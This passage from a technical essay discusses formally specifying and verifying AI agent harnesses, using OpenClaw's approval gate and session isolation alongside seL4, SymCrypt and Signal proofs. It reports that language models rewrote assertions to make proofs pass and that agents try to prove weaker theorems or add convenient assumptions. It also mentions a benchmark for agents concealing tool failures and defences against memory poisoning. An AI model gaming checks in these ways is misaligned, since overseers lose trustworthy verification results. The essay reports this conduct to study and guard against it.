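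Recorded runs are plentiful, and a tool can extract candidate specifications from them automatically. *Specification Engineering*, a report by Chechik, Kang and colleagues on a research seminar held in September 2025, includes a talk by Yi Li on smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. His group generated invariants from the harmless transactions in a contract's history. However, runs show what has happened, not what is forbidden. If an agent's owner has only ever approved commands in the morning, the rule "no approvals after noon" fits the data. An agent's runs also depend on the language model in use at the time. If the model never tried to reuse an approval, the runs don't show whether the harness would have refused.

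Finally, a team can require a new version to behave like the old one without writing that behaviour down. For an agent, the comparison makes sense only if both versions receive the same recorded outputs from the language model, so that any difference in the resulting tool calls comes from the harness. This is a good test for a rewrite that should not change behaviour. For other changes, it treats old bugs as requirements and reports deliberate improvements as violations. For example, OpenClaw 2026.8.1, which limited a saved "always allow" to one directory, would fail a comparison with its predecessor. The team would have to list the intended differences, which amounts to writing a small specification.

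### Specification mining

Researchers have automated parts of this work since the late 1990s. Daikon, a tool by Michael Ernst and colleagues, runs a program on its tests and records the values of variables at the start and end of each function. It begins with a long list of candidate relations, such as $x = 0$, $x < y$ or "this array is sorted", and deletes any that a run contradicts. Those that remain are likely invariants, and their quality depends on the tests. If every test uses one WhatsApp account, Daikon may well report that there is only one account.

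Specification mining takes its name from the 2002 paper *Mining Specifications* by Glenn Ammons, Rastislav Bodík and James Larus. They used recorded program runs to learn a finite-state machine that describes the permitted order of calls to a programming interface. They assumed that programs that mostly work must mostly use the interface correctly, so common patterns are probably rules and rare ones are suspect.

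Dawson Engler and colleagues had inferred rules from source code a year earlier. If a function uses a pointer, its programmer must believe that the pointer isn't null. If the function then checks whether the same pointer is null, either the use or the check is wrong or at least reflects confusion. They also looked for statistical patterns. If 99 out of 100 places that take a lock later release it, the remaining one is probably a bug. This method found hundreds of bugs in Linux and OpenBSD without being given the rules. It can't find mistakes that programmers make consistently, because it can't distinguish them from rules.

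### What language models can infer

Language models can read prose as well as code, so they can combine sources that older tools could not use. But stating a goal and finding the supporting conditions for a goal that somebody has already stated are quite different tasks, though both are called "writing a specification".

*LiveFMBench* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured the first task on 630 C programs. Each program contains an assertion, a condition that must hold at a certain line. The language model must add annotations that let Frama-C, an automatic verifier for C, prove the assertion. The hardest annotations to get right are loop invariants, which must hold on every pass through a loop. In the "Allow Once" example, the language model would receive the goal $n \le 1$ and have to find $n \le u$. The paper reports results separately for 360 of the programs, which come from a 2025 verification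 competition, because language models may have seen older programs and their annotations in training.

Some answers passed the verifier because the language model had altered the program or its assertions. In one case, an assertion required every element of an array to be zero, and the proof succeeded only after the language model rewrote the assertion to allow ones as well. Xu and colleagues therefore counted an answer only if it kept the program's structure and all of its original assertions intact. The table gives the average share of programs solved on the first attempt by nine language models that answered directly and six that reasoned first (some models are in both groups).

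| Programs | Language models | Passed the verifier | Passed with program and assertions intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Answering directly | 23.7% | 17.9% |
| Before 2025 | Reasoning first | 38.1% | 30.8% |
| From 2025 | Answering directly | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| From 2025 | Reasoning first | 12.4% | 10.2% |

Xu and colleagues summarise the difference between the last two columns as a drop of about 20 per cent, meaning a fifth of the successes rather than 20 percentage points. More attempts and feedback both help. DeepSeek-R1, the strongest model on the 2025 programs, solved 15.7 per cent of them at the first attempt and 47.5 per cent within 32 attempts. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 60.7 per cent of the older programs at the first attempt, up from 30.3 per cent, when used in a pipeline that asks for annotations piece by piece and filters them with the verifier. All these language models date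 from before the end of 2025, so current ones would probably do much better.

The important limitation here is that the benchmark supplies the assertion, and better language models won't change that. Thirty-two attempts help only because Frama-C can identify the one that works. Nobody has a comparable tool for deciding whether an assertion states what people want.

Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, come closer to the second task. Their system judges an agent's finished run against a request in ordinary language. A language model splits the request into small facts and reads off those that ordinary code can't extract from the run. The system then combines the facts in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and a solver computes the verdict. In the paper's illustration, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most \$800 and adds, "If flying, hotel must start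 on arrival day." The agent books a \$450 flight that arrives on 16 March and a \$300 hotel from 15 March. The budget condition becomes $750 \le 800$, which is true. The other condition becomes

$$\mathrm{flying} \Rightarrow \mathrm{checkin} \ge \mathrm{arrival},$$

which is false, so the system rejects the run.

The verdict is right, but the formula is wrong. "Start on arrival day" means $\mathrm{checkin} = \mathrm{arrival}$, but the formula would accept a hotel booking that starts a week late. The solver can't detect this because it receives only the formula, not the sentence. The slip is a little alarming because researchers chose this example to explain the method.

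Zhou and colleagues compared the system with two simpler uses of the same language model, Claude Opus 4.5. In one, the model judged the run directly, and in the other, it wrote and ran a Python script to check the constraints. The table shows the range of percentage accuracy over runs by seven agents.

| Benchmark | Subject | Direct judgement | Python script | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | Unsafe behaviour | 52.5–72.2 | 58.6–72.0 | 71.8–84.1 |
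| VitaBench | Users' constraints | 59.3–74.4 | 62.1–76.2 | 64.2–82.1 |
| Deceivers | Invented results | 60.8–71.3 | 70.2–80.2 | 89.6–96.9 |

The gain over direct judgement is largest on Deceivers, a benchmark that checks whether an agent admits that its tools failed. Deceivers also required the least translation, because FormalJudge applies the same 15 yes-or-no questions and five formulas to every task there, and the researchers appear to have designed them in advance. One formula, for instance, classifies a run as deceptive if a tool failed and the agent gave a substantial answer without telling the user about any problem. On VitaBench, where every user wants something different, the gain was 5 to 12 percentage points.

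Language models also supplied the reference answers for the first two benchmarks, by majority vote in the main protocol, so accuracy on those benchmarks measures agreement with other language models, not with users. Zhou and colleagues trace most of the remaining errors to the two steps the language model performs, splitting up the request and reading facts from the run. This fits the low translation scores Dantas and colleagues cite.

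Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed raised a more basic doubt at the seminar that Chechik and colleagues document. He questioned whether the requirements already contain all the information the formal version needs, as treating the task as translation assumes. In a preliminary study, he gave people and systems of language-model agents the same problem of designing search-and-rescue drones. The agents wrote well-formed documents but fixed details too early and let the meaning of terms drift. He calls the results "specifictions".

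### Two claims about sessions

OpenClaw's documentation contains a good example of a sentence that lacks the necessary information. One of the claims that its developers model-check is that direct messages from distinct peers do not end up in the same session "unless explicitly linked or configured". A peer is whoever is at the other end of a direct chat, and linking tells OpenClaw that two accounts belong to the same person. For any two direct messages $m_1$ and $m_2$ from peers $p_1$ and $p_2$, a naive formal version is

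$$p_1 \ne p_2 \;\wedge\; \neg\,\mathrm{linked}(p_1, p_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{session}(m_1) \ne \mathrm{session}(m_2).$$

This leaves out "or configured", which seems harmless as long as nobody has configured anything.

Suppose somebody installs OpenClaw, keeps the default settings and lets two people, Alice and Bob, write to it. The dmScope setting determines how the harness groups direct messages, and its default value, "main", gives every direct message to an agent the same session key. If Alice and Bob each send a message, both messages land in one session even though nobody has linked the two senders, so the formula is false after two steps. OpenClaw's session documentation warns that Bob would be able to see Alice's private messages in this case.

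Yet another claim on OpenClaw's list of model-checked claims describes the sharing as intended. The default scope, it reads, shares one rolling session across a single owner's direct messages. That is convenient for someone who writes to their assistant from WhatsApp in the morning and Telegram in the evening. The two claims are compatible only on some readings, and a person has to choose among them:

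- Does a default count as "configured"? If only a deliberate choice counts, every default installation that accepts two people breaks the first claim. If any setting in force counts, none does.
- Is a peer a person, an account or an identifier? The owner's WhatsApp and Telegram accounts are two accounts of one person. Conversely, the "per-peer" scope separates senders by identifier across all channels, so two strangers might share a session if two services gave them the same identifier.
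- Who makes sure that there is a single owner? OpenClaw's developers expect people with shared inboxes to choose an isolating scope, and a security audit recommends one when it detects several users. The harness could instead refuse a second person until the owner changes the setting.
- What happens to old messages? Changing the scope today doesn't remove what Alice wrote in the shared transcript yesterday.
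- Is the session the right thing to protect? If the harness loads the same MEMORY.md file into both sessions, the language model can still tell Bob what Alice wrote. A person who cares about privacy probably wants an information-flow property.

The project's history helps with the first question. A copy of OpenClaw's *Session Management* (2026) shows that a commit of 16 January 2026 added dmScope to isolate multiple users, so sharing came first and isolation was the later option. Older OpenClaw documentation calls the default fine for single-user setups and recommends isolation once more than one sender has approval. The developers therefore most likely regard "main" as a configuration meant for one person. Let $s(m)$ be the scope in force for the message $m$, and let $\mathrm{group}(p)$ be the set of peers linked with $p$, including $p$. A better candidate has two parts:

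$$s(m_1) \ne \mathrm{main} \,\wedge\, s(m_2) \ne \mathrm{main} \,\wedge\, \mathrm{group}(p_1) \ne \mathrm{group}(p_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{session}(m_1) \ne \mathrm{session}(m_2),$$

$$s(m) = \mathrm{main} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the sender of } m \text{ is the owner}.$$

The harness can't establish the second part, because it has no record of who is holding the phone. The team can state it as an assumption about how people use OpenClaw, or replace it with something the harness can check, such as a limit of one linked group under "main". The documents leave the other questions open.

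### When the code is the evidence

If a formal specification merely describes what a program does, the program satisfies it, bugs included. A tool that inferred specifications from the code alone would therefore approve any behaviour. It would settle the session question by concluding that sharing is correct, because the code shares sessions by default. From the loop behind the Google Chat flaw, it would infer that the program should choose the first matching account, and it would report no error.

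One way out is to take the rule from an outside authority, such as a published protocol. This leads to the opposite mistake when the developers have departed from the protocol on purpose. Cheng and colleagues met such a case in MongoDB, a database that keeps copies of its data on several servers. Its replication follows Raft, a protocol by which servers agree on a common log of operations. An entry in the log is committed once a majority of servers hold it, and from then on the system should never lose it. For etcd's Raft library, which follows the protocol here, Specula's agents wrote the invariant

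$$\mathrm{commitIndex}[s] \le \mathrm{durable}[s]$$

for every server $s$. The left side is the position of the last entry that the server considers committed, and the right side is how far its log has reached durable storage.

MongoDB can break this rule. To make writes faster, an operator can configure it to report an entry as committed once a majority of servers hold it in memory, before they have flushed it to disk. If those servers all lost power at that moment, the entry could be lost. A checker armed with the textbook rule would report a serious bug, and MongoDB's developers would reply that the behaviour is deliberate. Specula's agents found the revision in which MongoDB began to decide commitment from the log in memory, and they adopted a weaker invariant:

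$$\mathrm{commitIndex}[s] \le \mathrm{length}(\mathrm{log}[s]).$$

A server must not report an entry as committed until the entry is in its own log, but the log does not have to be on disk.

The code would look the same if a programmer had forgotten to wait for the disk. The revision history separates the two explanations, but it is imperfect evidence because a misguided commit leaves the same kind of record as a wise one. The weaker rule is plausible here because it gives up durability for speed, a tradeoff that database engineers understand. If the tradeoff were less familiar, somebody would have to ask the developers.

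Inferring a specification from code isn't always circular, because a rule inferred from one part of a program can expose a mistake in another, as Engler and colleagues showed. In SONiC, an operating system for network switches, one component notifies every dependent part when it sets up a group of switches. Specula's agents inferred that it must also notify them when it takes the group down. The code that takes the group down doesn't do this, which is a bug.

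The circularity can return when a check fails. Cheng and colleagues distinguish three explanations for a violation: the formal model is inaccurate, the code has a bug, or the invariant is wrong. Their agents revised invariants for 36 of the 48 systems they examined. In SONiC's link manager, the agents started from the rule that a link's two gateways are never both on standby. The checker found legitimate exceptions, such as the moment when one gateway hands over to the other, and the agents revised the rule four times before it held. Each exception may have been valid, but agents that can always revise the rule can also explain away a real bug. Cheng and colleagues guard against this by requiring strong evidence that the original invariant was wrong. They offer no formal guarantee that the agents judge this correctly, but in their experience the agents usually do.

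### Testing a candidate specification

Most people who write a specification spend too little effort checking whether it is right. Chechik and colleagues summarise talks by Pamela Zave of Princeton, who has built a large formal model of network architecture. In that model, 62 per cent of the code exists only for validation.

A simple way to test a candidate specification is to plant a bug and see whether the specification catches it. Many of OpenClaw's claims, including the first session claim, come with a deliberately faulty version of the formal model, on which the checker has to produce a counterexample. Take the two-part session property, and suppose that the general scope is "main" but the owner has set "per-peer" for Telegram. The planted bug makes the harness ignore settings for individual channels, so Alice and Bob share a session on Telegram. If the formula uses the scope that the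 harness computed, then $s(m)$ is "main" and the first part no longer applies. The second part, if it is an assumption, excludes the run altogether, and the property misses the bug. To catch it, the formula has to work out the scope from the owner's settings. Relying on the harness's own scope is a small case of the circularity problem. This method can only test for bugs that somebody has thought of.

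The session property also shows how a check can succeed without testing anything. An "if–then" statement is vacuously true whenever its "if" part is false. Under the default scope, the "if" part of the first condition is never true, so a model checker reports success however badly the harness isolates people under the other scopes. The same happens if the formal model contains only one peer. To detect this, one can run the checker on the claim that the "if" part never holds. If it finds no counterexample, the original success was vacuous. Otherwise, the counterexample is a run in which two unlinked people write under an isolating scope, so the original check covers at least that situation.

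Neither method can establish whether the property is the one people want, so somebody has to ask them. Few owners of a personal assistant can read the formulas above, but most can answer a question about a concrete case, such as this one: "Alice tells your assistant about her divorce on WhatsApp. Bob then asks it on Telegram what's new. May it use what Alice wrote?" The best cases are those that one candidate property allows and another forbids, because either answer eliminates one of them. At the same seminar, Daniel Neider described a way to automate part of this. An engineer writes a formula with gaps and supplies examples of good and bad behaviour, and an algorithm fills the gaps so that the formula fits the examples.

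How the cases are presented matters. Alcino Cunha and colleagues ran a large study with students learning Alloy, a specification language whose tool draws a counterexample when an answer is wrong. None of the kinds of hint they tested improved what the students retained, and only pointing to the exact location of the error improved their immediate performance. Those students were trying to repair formulas, which is harder than saying whether a story has the right ending, but the result is still a reason to avoid handing people raw counterexamples. When people must read formulas, simpler ones help. In an experiment with 181 participants, Shahar Maoz and Ilia Shevrin found that removing negations and reducing the number of operators were among the changes that most improved comprehension. The naive session formula has three negations, counting the two "not equal" signs.

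The last safeguard is a record of where each property came from. Specula's agents must name the code, issue, commit or comment behind every invariant, so a reviewer can see which ones rest on the code alone and need a second look. For the session property, the record would list both claims, the January 2026 commit, and the person who decided that a default counts as configured. It should also name any language model that drafted the property. A working group at the seminar worried about bias when the same language model writes both the code and its specification, since one misunderstanding could appear in both and pass every check. A reviewer still has to open the sources, because a real citation may not support the rule. When OpenClaw's developers next change how sessions work, they can use the record to find the properties to reconsider.

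## Building a verified agent from a specification

Once someone who can speak for a project has accepted a formal specification, a team can write new software to meet it. The work has three levels: the specification, the design and the code. The specification is the most abstract, and for the approval gate it consists of four collections and three kinds of step. The design sets out how a program will do the same thing, for example with a table of approvals on disk and a component that starts processes. The code is what the machine runs. The team proves that the specification has the properties people care about, and then that each lower level behaves only in ways that the level above allows. A proof assistant checks both proofs.

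### Proving the approval gate

The gate keeps approvals in $A$, used tokens in $U$ and executions in $E$, and it runs a command $c$ under a token $t$ only if $(t,c)$ is in $A$ and $t$ is not in $U$. We want to prove that no token occurs twice in $E$. This is true at the start, because $E$ is empty, but as in the "Allow Once" example, the condition is too weak for the induction. Consider the state

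$$A = \{(t,c)\}, \qquad U = \varnothing, \qquad E = [(t,c)].$$

No token occurs twice in $E$, so the condition holds. But the gate may execute $c$ again, because $(t,c)$ is in $A$ and $t$ is not in $U$. $E$ then becomes $[(t,c),(t,c)]$, and the condition is false.

The gate can never actually reach that state, because it adds a token to $U$ whenever it adds an entry to $E$. The condition doesn't mention $U$, however, so we have to add this fact to it. Let $\mathrm{tok}(E)$ be the set of tokens that occur in $E$. The stronger invariant has three parts:

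1. every pair in $E$ is also in $A$;
2. no token occurs twice in $E$;
3. $U = \mathrm{tok}(E)$.

All three hold at the start, when everything is empty. A Propose step changes only the set of proposed commands, which the invariant doesn't mention. An Approve step only adds a pair to $A$, so every pair in $E$ is still there. That leaves Execute. The gate requires $t \notin U$, and by part 3 this means that $t$ does not occur in $E$. Appending $(t,c)$ therefore creates no repetition, which gives part 2. The pair was in $A$, which gives part 1. If $U'$ and $E'$ are the new values, then

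$$U' = U \cup \{t\} = \mathrm{tok}(E) \cup \{t\} = \mathrm{tok}(E'),$$

which gives part 3 and completes the proof. It covers any number of commands and approvals, and any language model. It also follows that no command runs more often than the user approved it, since the entries in $E$ are all different members of $A$.

The proof does not use the rule that each approval gets a new token. If the harness reissued a spent token by mistake, the gate would block a command the user had just approved, which is annoying but safe.

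### Refinement

A program refines a specification if the specification allows everything the program can do, when described in the specification's terms. The usual proof uses a mapping $f$ from the program's states to the specification's states. The mapping must send initial states to initial states, and for every program step from $x$ to $x'$, either the specification must have a step from $f(x)$ to $f(x')$, or the step must be internal to the program, with $f(x) = f(x')$. By induction, $f$ sends every reachable state of the program to a reachable state of the specification, so the specification's invariants carry over to the program.

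The gate executes a command in one step, but a real harness needs at least two. Suppose it first marks the token as spent on disk and then starts the process. Let $f$ set $E$ to the list of processes the harness has actually started, and $U$ to the tokens in that list. Marking the token then leaves the specification's state unchanged, and starting the process is the Execute step. To show that the specification allows this step, we have to show that no earlier process used the same token. This follows from an invariant of the program. The harness marks only fresh tokens, each marking leads to at most one launch, and a crash discards any pending launch. If the harness crashes between the two steps, the approved command never runs. The specification permits this because it doesn't require approved commands to run.

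If the harness instead launches the command before marking the token, a crash between those two steps may lead it to start the command again after a restart. In the specification, the second launch would be an Execute step with a token already in $U$. The specification allows no such step, so the refinement proof cannot succeed. An ordinary test would find the bug only if it crashed the harness between those two steps.

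Refinement preserves invariants, but it can destroy information-flow properties. The specification lets the harness choose any token that it has never issued before. An implementation could build each token from the user's private notes in MEMORY.md plus a counter. Every step would satisfy the specification, but anyone who saw a token could read the notes. To avoid this kind of leak, the developers of the microkernel seL4 removed such free choices from their specification before they proved an information-flow theorem in 2013.

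### seL4 and CompCert

Gerwin Klein and colleagues finished the first full proof of the seL4 kernel in 2009. They used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to show that about 8,700 lines of C refine an abstract specification, by way of an executable design derived from a Haskell prototype. The proof took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Klein and colleagues attributed about nine of those years to tools, libraries and general research, and eleven to seL4 itself, so a second kernel would take less work. The 2009 proof assumed that the C compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and some 600 lines of assembly were correct.

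CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, can remove most of the compiler from another program's trusted base. Leroy's team proved that the compiled program refines its source, meaning that if the source has no undefined behaviour and CompCert compiles it, the assembly code does only what the source allows. They wrote most of the compiler in the language of the proof assistant Rocq so that they could prove theorems about the compiler's own code. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* gives the effort as six years, which should be six person-years.

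Both teams wrote their software with the proof in mind and could change the code when a proof became awkward. They also knew fairly well what they wanted to prove, because the C language has a written standard and seL4's designers controlled their own interface.

### Cheaper proofs for cryptography

*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) reports proofs for 16,680 lines of Rust code, some of it new and some from SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows. The researchers start from code as engineers wrote it. A tool called Charon extracts the Rust compiler's intermediate version of a program, and a second tool, Aeneas, translates this into Lean functions without pointers or memory. Separately, the researchers transcribe the public standard into Lean, line by line where they can. Language-model agents then write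 proofs that the translated code meets the standard, and Lean checks them.

One small function from the paper, simplified from the key-exchange algorithm ML-KEM, computes the remainder of $x$ on division by $Q = 3329$. Instead of dividing, it multiplies $x$ by $R = 1{,}290{,}168$, which is $2^{32}/Q$ rounded up, drops the last 32 bits to get a quotient $q$, and returns $x - qQ$. The theorem states that if $x < 2Q$, the function returns $x \bmod Q$ and never crashes. Aeneas turns every possible overflow into an explicit failure, so the proof has to exclude each one. After the first multiplication, three goals remain: $qQ$ must fit into 64 bits, $x - qQ$ must not be negative, and the result must equal $x \bmod Q$. Lean proves all three automatically. The proof of any function that calls this one must then show that $x < 2Q$.

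The sizes, in lines, show where the bulk of the work lies:

| Component | Text of the standard | Formal specification | Rust code | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-3 (hashing) | 1,847 | 140 | 1,741 | 10,823 |
| ML-KEM (key exchange) | 3,628 | 308 | 2,349 | 25,389 |
| ML-DSA (signatures) | 4,192 | 500 | 3,352 | 35,006 |
| Everything verified | 25,729 | 2,827 | 16,680 | 124,777 |

A reviewer has to read the specification and the main theorem statements, but not the proofs. The whole development, including definitions, lemmas and generated code, is 237,160 lines of Lean.

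Early in the project, one component of ML-KEM took about six months to verify. By September 2026, an agent needed about a week, plus a few days of human review, to formalise, implement and verify another whole algorithm. Ho and colleagues don't claim a precise speed-up, because their tools improved along with the agents. They estimate that a proof from scratch costs a few dollars per line of Rust, which would put the total in the tens of thousands of dollars, excluding salaries. The cost is still falling. Of three language models tested on seven hard proofs, only Claude Opus 5 finished them all in single sessions, and it was about 2.5 times cheaper than Opus 4.8.

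The most relevant finding for agents concerns SHA-3. The standard describes hashing as a single operation that takes all the input and returns all the output. SymCrypt also lets a program add input and extract output piece by piece, and the standard doesn't define this behavior. The researchers had to specify it themselves, so they attached to each state a history of the bytes absorbed and returned so far, which exists only in the proof. One branch of the proof then could not be completed, because when a call began in the middle of an eight-byte word, the code overwrote bytes it had just produced. The agent drafted a bug report and a one-line fix. (SymCrypt's developers had found the same bug by testing.) The bug was in the code that keeps state between calls, for which no standard existed, and an agent's harness consists largely of such code.

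*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger drop in cost. The original proof of curve25519-dalek, a widely used Rust library, took three people five months of focused effort, according to its developers. The paper's system, CryptoProver, produced a new proof in 11.4 hours for \$466.99 in recorded API fees. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because CryptoProver started with the contracts for the library's public functions and a trusted collection of definitions and arithmetic facts, and had to find only the internal specifications and the proofs.

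### What the proofs trust

Ho and colleagues' trusted base includes the Rust compiler, the processor, Charon, Aeneas and the core of Lean. Some library functions and processor instructions have no translation, so the researchers wrote assumptions about them by hand and tested these where possible. They also trust that any code calling the verified functions meets those functions' preconditions. The theorems don't cover timing leaks, which SymCrypt tests for separately. The formal specification also has to match the standard, which people check by reading the two side by side and running the specification on official test cases.

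The agents are not in the trusted base, because Lean rejects a wrong proof whoever wrote it. But an agent can get a proof accepted by proving something weaker than intended or by adding a convenient assumption. Ho and colleagues report that language models still try both. While proving, the agents in their project may not edit specifications, assumptions or code without human approval. Independent agents and people review each stage, and people read the final theorem statements.

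Mathematicians face the same problem with proofs by AI. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, explains that AI-generated Lean code needs some tests before anyone relies on it. According to the post, nobody has yet run these tests systematically on OpenAI's recent release of 722 papers, around 45 per cent of which came with Lean code. The post also mentions that Lean itself recently had a soundness bug, a flaw in the checker that could let a false theorem through. Such bugs are rare, and a second, independent checker would probably catch a proof that exploited one, so a badly stated theorem seems the greater danger for a harness.

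### Signal's library, down to machine code

Google DeepMind announced its AlphaProof Code system in November 2026. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes its use on the cryptographic core of the messaging app Signal. The technical paper is *AlphaProof Code: Verifying Signal's Security at the Machine-Code Level*, by Swarat Chaudhuri, Andrew Ferraiuolo and colleagues.

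The proof is about a program already compiled for Arm processors, so the compiler doesn't have to be trusted. This is a test program, or harness, that combines libsignal, the library inside the Signal app, with a little surrounding code. It covers one-to-one sessions and messaging, not the whole library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026). The theorems deal with PQXDH, which two people use to first establish a shared secret, and the Triple Ratchet, which keeps replacing their keys as they talk. According to Libnanews, the theorems cover confidentiality, authentication and protection after certain compromises, but the low-level cryptographic operations appear only as contracts and assumptions. Proofs like those for SymCrypt or curve25519-dalek could in principle replace some of these assumptions.

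The agents first wrote Lean definitions of the processor's instructions, registers and memory, and of how Linux runs a process. People and agents then drafted the security specifications together, and human experts reviewed every one. Tom's Hardware reports 1.2 million lines of Lean for reasoning about the protocol and 5.3 million for showing that the binary meets the specification. The summary on DeepMind's announcement gives a lower figure, "over three million lines" of proof, perhaps because it counts different files. Libnanews reports that people had to trust about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description, so even on the lower count, Lean checked more than a hundred lines for each trusted line.

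The verification took four weeks. Kohli and Chaudhuri, quoted in ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), say that such a task has historically taken expert teams years. However, the four weeks exclude earlier formal work at Signal, which DeepMind's researchers acknowledge made the analysis faster, and DeepMind has not disclosed what the project cost, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*. *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* (Bhargavan, 2025) describes that earlier work, in which the verification company Cryspen helped Signal analyse and improve PQXDH after its publication in 2023, and later took part in designing Signal's new ratchet from the beginning.

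The researchers also put two previously fixed bugs back into an isolated copy of the code. In both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. Such a proof is better evidence than a failure to find a security proof, which might only mean that the agents weren't good enough. The proofs also show that the specifications are strong enough to exclude at least those two bugs.

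Tom's Hardware quotes the researchers as saying that "the majority of our effort went not into proofs but into specifications". They added that writing specifications against real code was also "a stress test for the literature".

The SymCrypt and Signal projects both started from published standards or protocols. DeepMind verified existing code, while Ho and colleagues verified a mix of existing and new code. Both projects therefore show how much work a proof takes once a specification exists, or nearly exists, but they don't show that a team could get a specification for OpenClaw in four weeks. If specifications took most of the effort for a protocol that cryptographers had studied for years, they would probably take an even larger share for an agent.

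The tools don't yet fit agents well either. Aeneas doesn't support concurrency, but a harness handles several conversations and tools at once. OpenClaw is also written in TypeScript rather than Rust. A June presentation from Lean (2026) lists Aeneas among the tools that turn code and specifications into proof obligations, an approach it says has not scaled so far in proof assistants. Ho and colleagues' results suggest that the approach can scale further than it had, but they needed a special command to break large functions into pieces, and their functions had exact mathematical definitions to meet.

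### Verified parts of agents

Work on agents has so far produced verified components. *Agenra* has an authorisation core in Lean. *L3M* has a harness with theorems about some of its mechanisms, but none about a whole session. *PerMIT* protects an agent's persistent memory, where one planted sentence can influence many later conversations.

*PerMIT*'s Lean development contains an executable interpreter for a single user. In that setting, the action integrity theorem guarantees the integrity of the agent's protected actions. A second theorem, reasoning integrity, compares two runs in which attackers choose their attacks independently and the agent may follow any strategy. If the transcripts match, the two runs perform the same operations, give the same replies, leave the same records at the points where actions take effect, and end with the same protected memory. Pasted text may differ. This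 property is close to noninterference, but it applies only to runs with matching transcripts.

Some of *PerMIT*'s other results have only paper proofs, unchecked by a proof assistant. The paper also documents ten differences between its definitions and the Lean version, and corrections to the specification that the researchers found only while writing the Lean proofs. For instance, the interpreter returns one selected element when the agent directly uses a reference to a whole collection, and records extra information about the choice. The Lean theorems contain no unfinished proofs, so readers can be fairly confident in them. Whether the theorems hold for a deployed agent depends on how closely its memory code follows the interpreter.

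None of these three systems is a complete agent proved against a complete specification. A harness also has to deliver messages, merge duplicates, manage sessions, run schedules, load plugins and recover from crashes, and all of these functions would need specifications before anyone could prove them correct. A more modest approach would put a small verified gate inside an ordinary harness and leave the rest unverified. The theorem about the gate would still hold, but its practical value would depend on complete mediation, meaning that the unverified code has no other way to start a process. A team could enforce this by running the rest of the harness under an operating-system account that isn't allowed to start programs or reach the network, which would add the operating system to the trusted base.

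### Replacing an agent that people already use

A team that replaces SymCrypt's C code with verified Rust has few questions to settle about its output, because the standard specifies every byte and official test cases help confirm it. Ho and colleagues still had to match an existing C interface and share data structures with the old code, but SymCrypt's engineers could tell them what was required. OpenClaw's documentation leaves much more unspecified, and people already rely on what the program does today. Hyrum Wright, an engineer at Google, observed that once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on every observable behaviour, whether or not it is documented.

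The new specification can require each such behaviour, forbid it or leave it open. For example, the cache that detects duplicate messages works only within limits of time and size. A specification could require exactly these limits, but that would turn an engineering compromise into a rule. It could forbid duplicate runs altogether, but the harness would then have to remember every message indefinitely. Or it could require protection within the limits and leave open how duplicates outside them are handled. The old behaviour and a longer-lasting cache on disk would then both refine the specification. Leaving a behaviour open is often sensible, but a later version can then change it without breaking any proof, and users may notice the change.

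Other cases require a decision about whether to keep existing behavior. The code behind OpenClaw's Google Chat connection once took the first matching account, which a replacement should not preserve. The default that puts all direct messages into one session is harder to decide on, because it benefits single owners. A replacement has to keep it, change it, or refuse a second sender until the owner chooses. A proof can't help with this choice, because a correct program could meet a specification for any of these options.

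The language model depends on the old harness too. Suppose the old harness answers a blocked command with "command failed" and the new one with "approval required". Both versions satisfy the gate's specification, but the first message may lead the language model to try a different command, while the second may lead it to ask the user. Instructions in skills and system prompts may also refer to the old wording. Replaying the language model's recorded outputs through both versions would miss the change in its behavior, because the model would have responded differently to the new message.

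People writing a new proof also tend to overlook stored data. The induction for the gate starts with empty collections, but a replacement agent starts with the old agent's saved approvals, scheduled jobs, transcripts and memory files. The proof therefore needs a new base case showing that the imported data satisfies the invariant. *PerMIT* allows for this by stating its action theorem twice, once for an empty store and once for any state that satisfies the invariant. An import program could check each old record and discard any that violate the invariant, but some users would then lose approvals or notes that had worked for months. The team would have to decide whether the cleaner guarantee is worth that loss.

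### What a later change costs

Agent software changes often, and each change can invalidate part of a proof. The gate has three kinds of step and its invariant has three parts, so the induction has nine small proof obligations besides the base case. A new kind of step adds three more.

Suppose users ask for a way to revoke an approval, and a developer implements it by deleting the pair $(t,c)$ from $A$. Two of the new obligations are easy to prove because $U$ and $E$ don't change. The third fails because, if $c$ has already run, its entry in $E$ no longer has a partner in $A$, which makes part 1 of the invariant false. Nothing unsafe has happened, since the user had approved the command when it ran, but the specification was written as if approvals last forever. The team can keep $A$ as a permanent record and add a set $R$ of revoked tokens, with a rule that Execute requires $t \notin R$.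 The old proof then needs only small changes.

But users will expect a new guarantee, that a command never runs if they revoke its approval in time. To state it, the team can record the set of tokens that were still unused when the user revoked them, and prove that none of these ever occurs in $E$. The refinement proof must also cover a revocation that arrives after the harness has marked a token as spent but before it starts the process. In the specification the command hasn't run yet, so it must not run, and the harness has to check $R$ again just before the launch. If the check and the launch are separate steps, a revocation may still arrive between them. The developers need a lock that holds back revocations during both steps, or a weaker guarantee that allows for a short delay.

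Klein and colleagues measured how much work it took to change seL4 and repair its proof. A new system call that combined several existing ones took a day to design and implement, and repairing the proof took less than a person-week. A change to the way programs reply to each other touched less than 5 per cent of the code but affected assumptions throughout the kernel. Repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17 per cent of the original effort, so the number of changed lines was a poor guide to the work required. Revoking approvals is like the second change because it affects every rule that mentions an approval.

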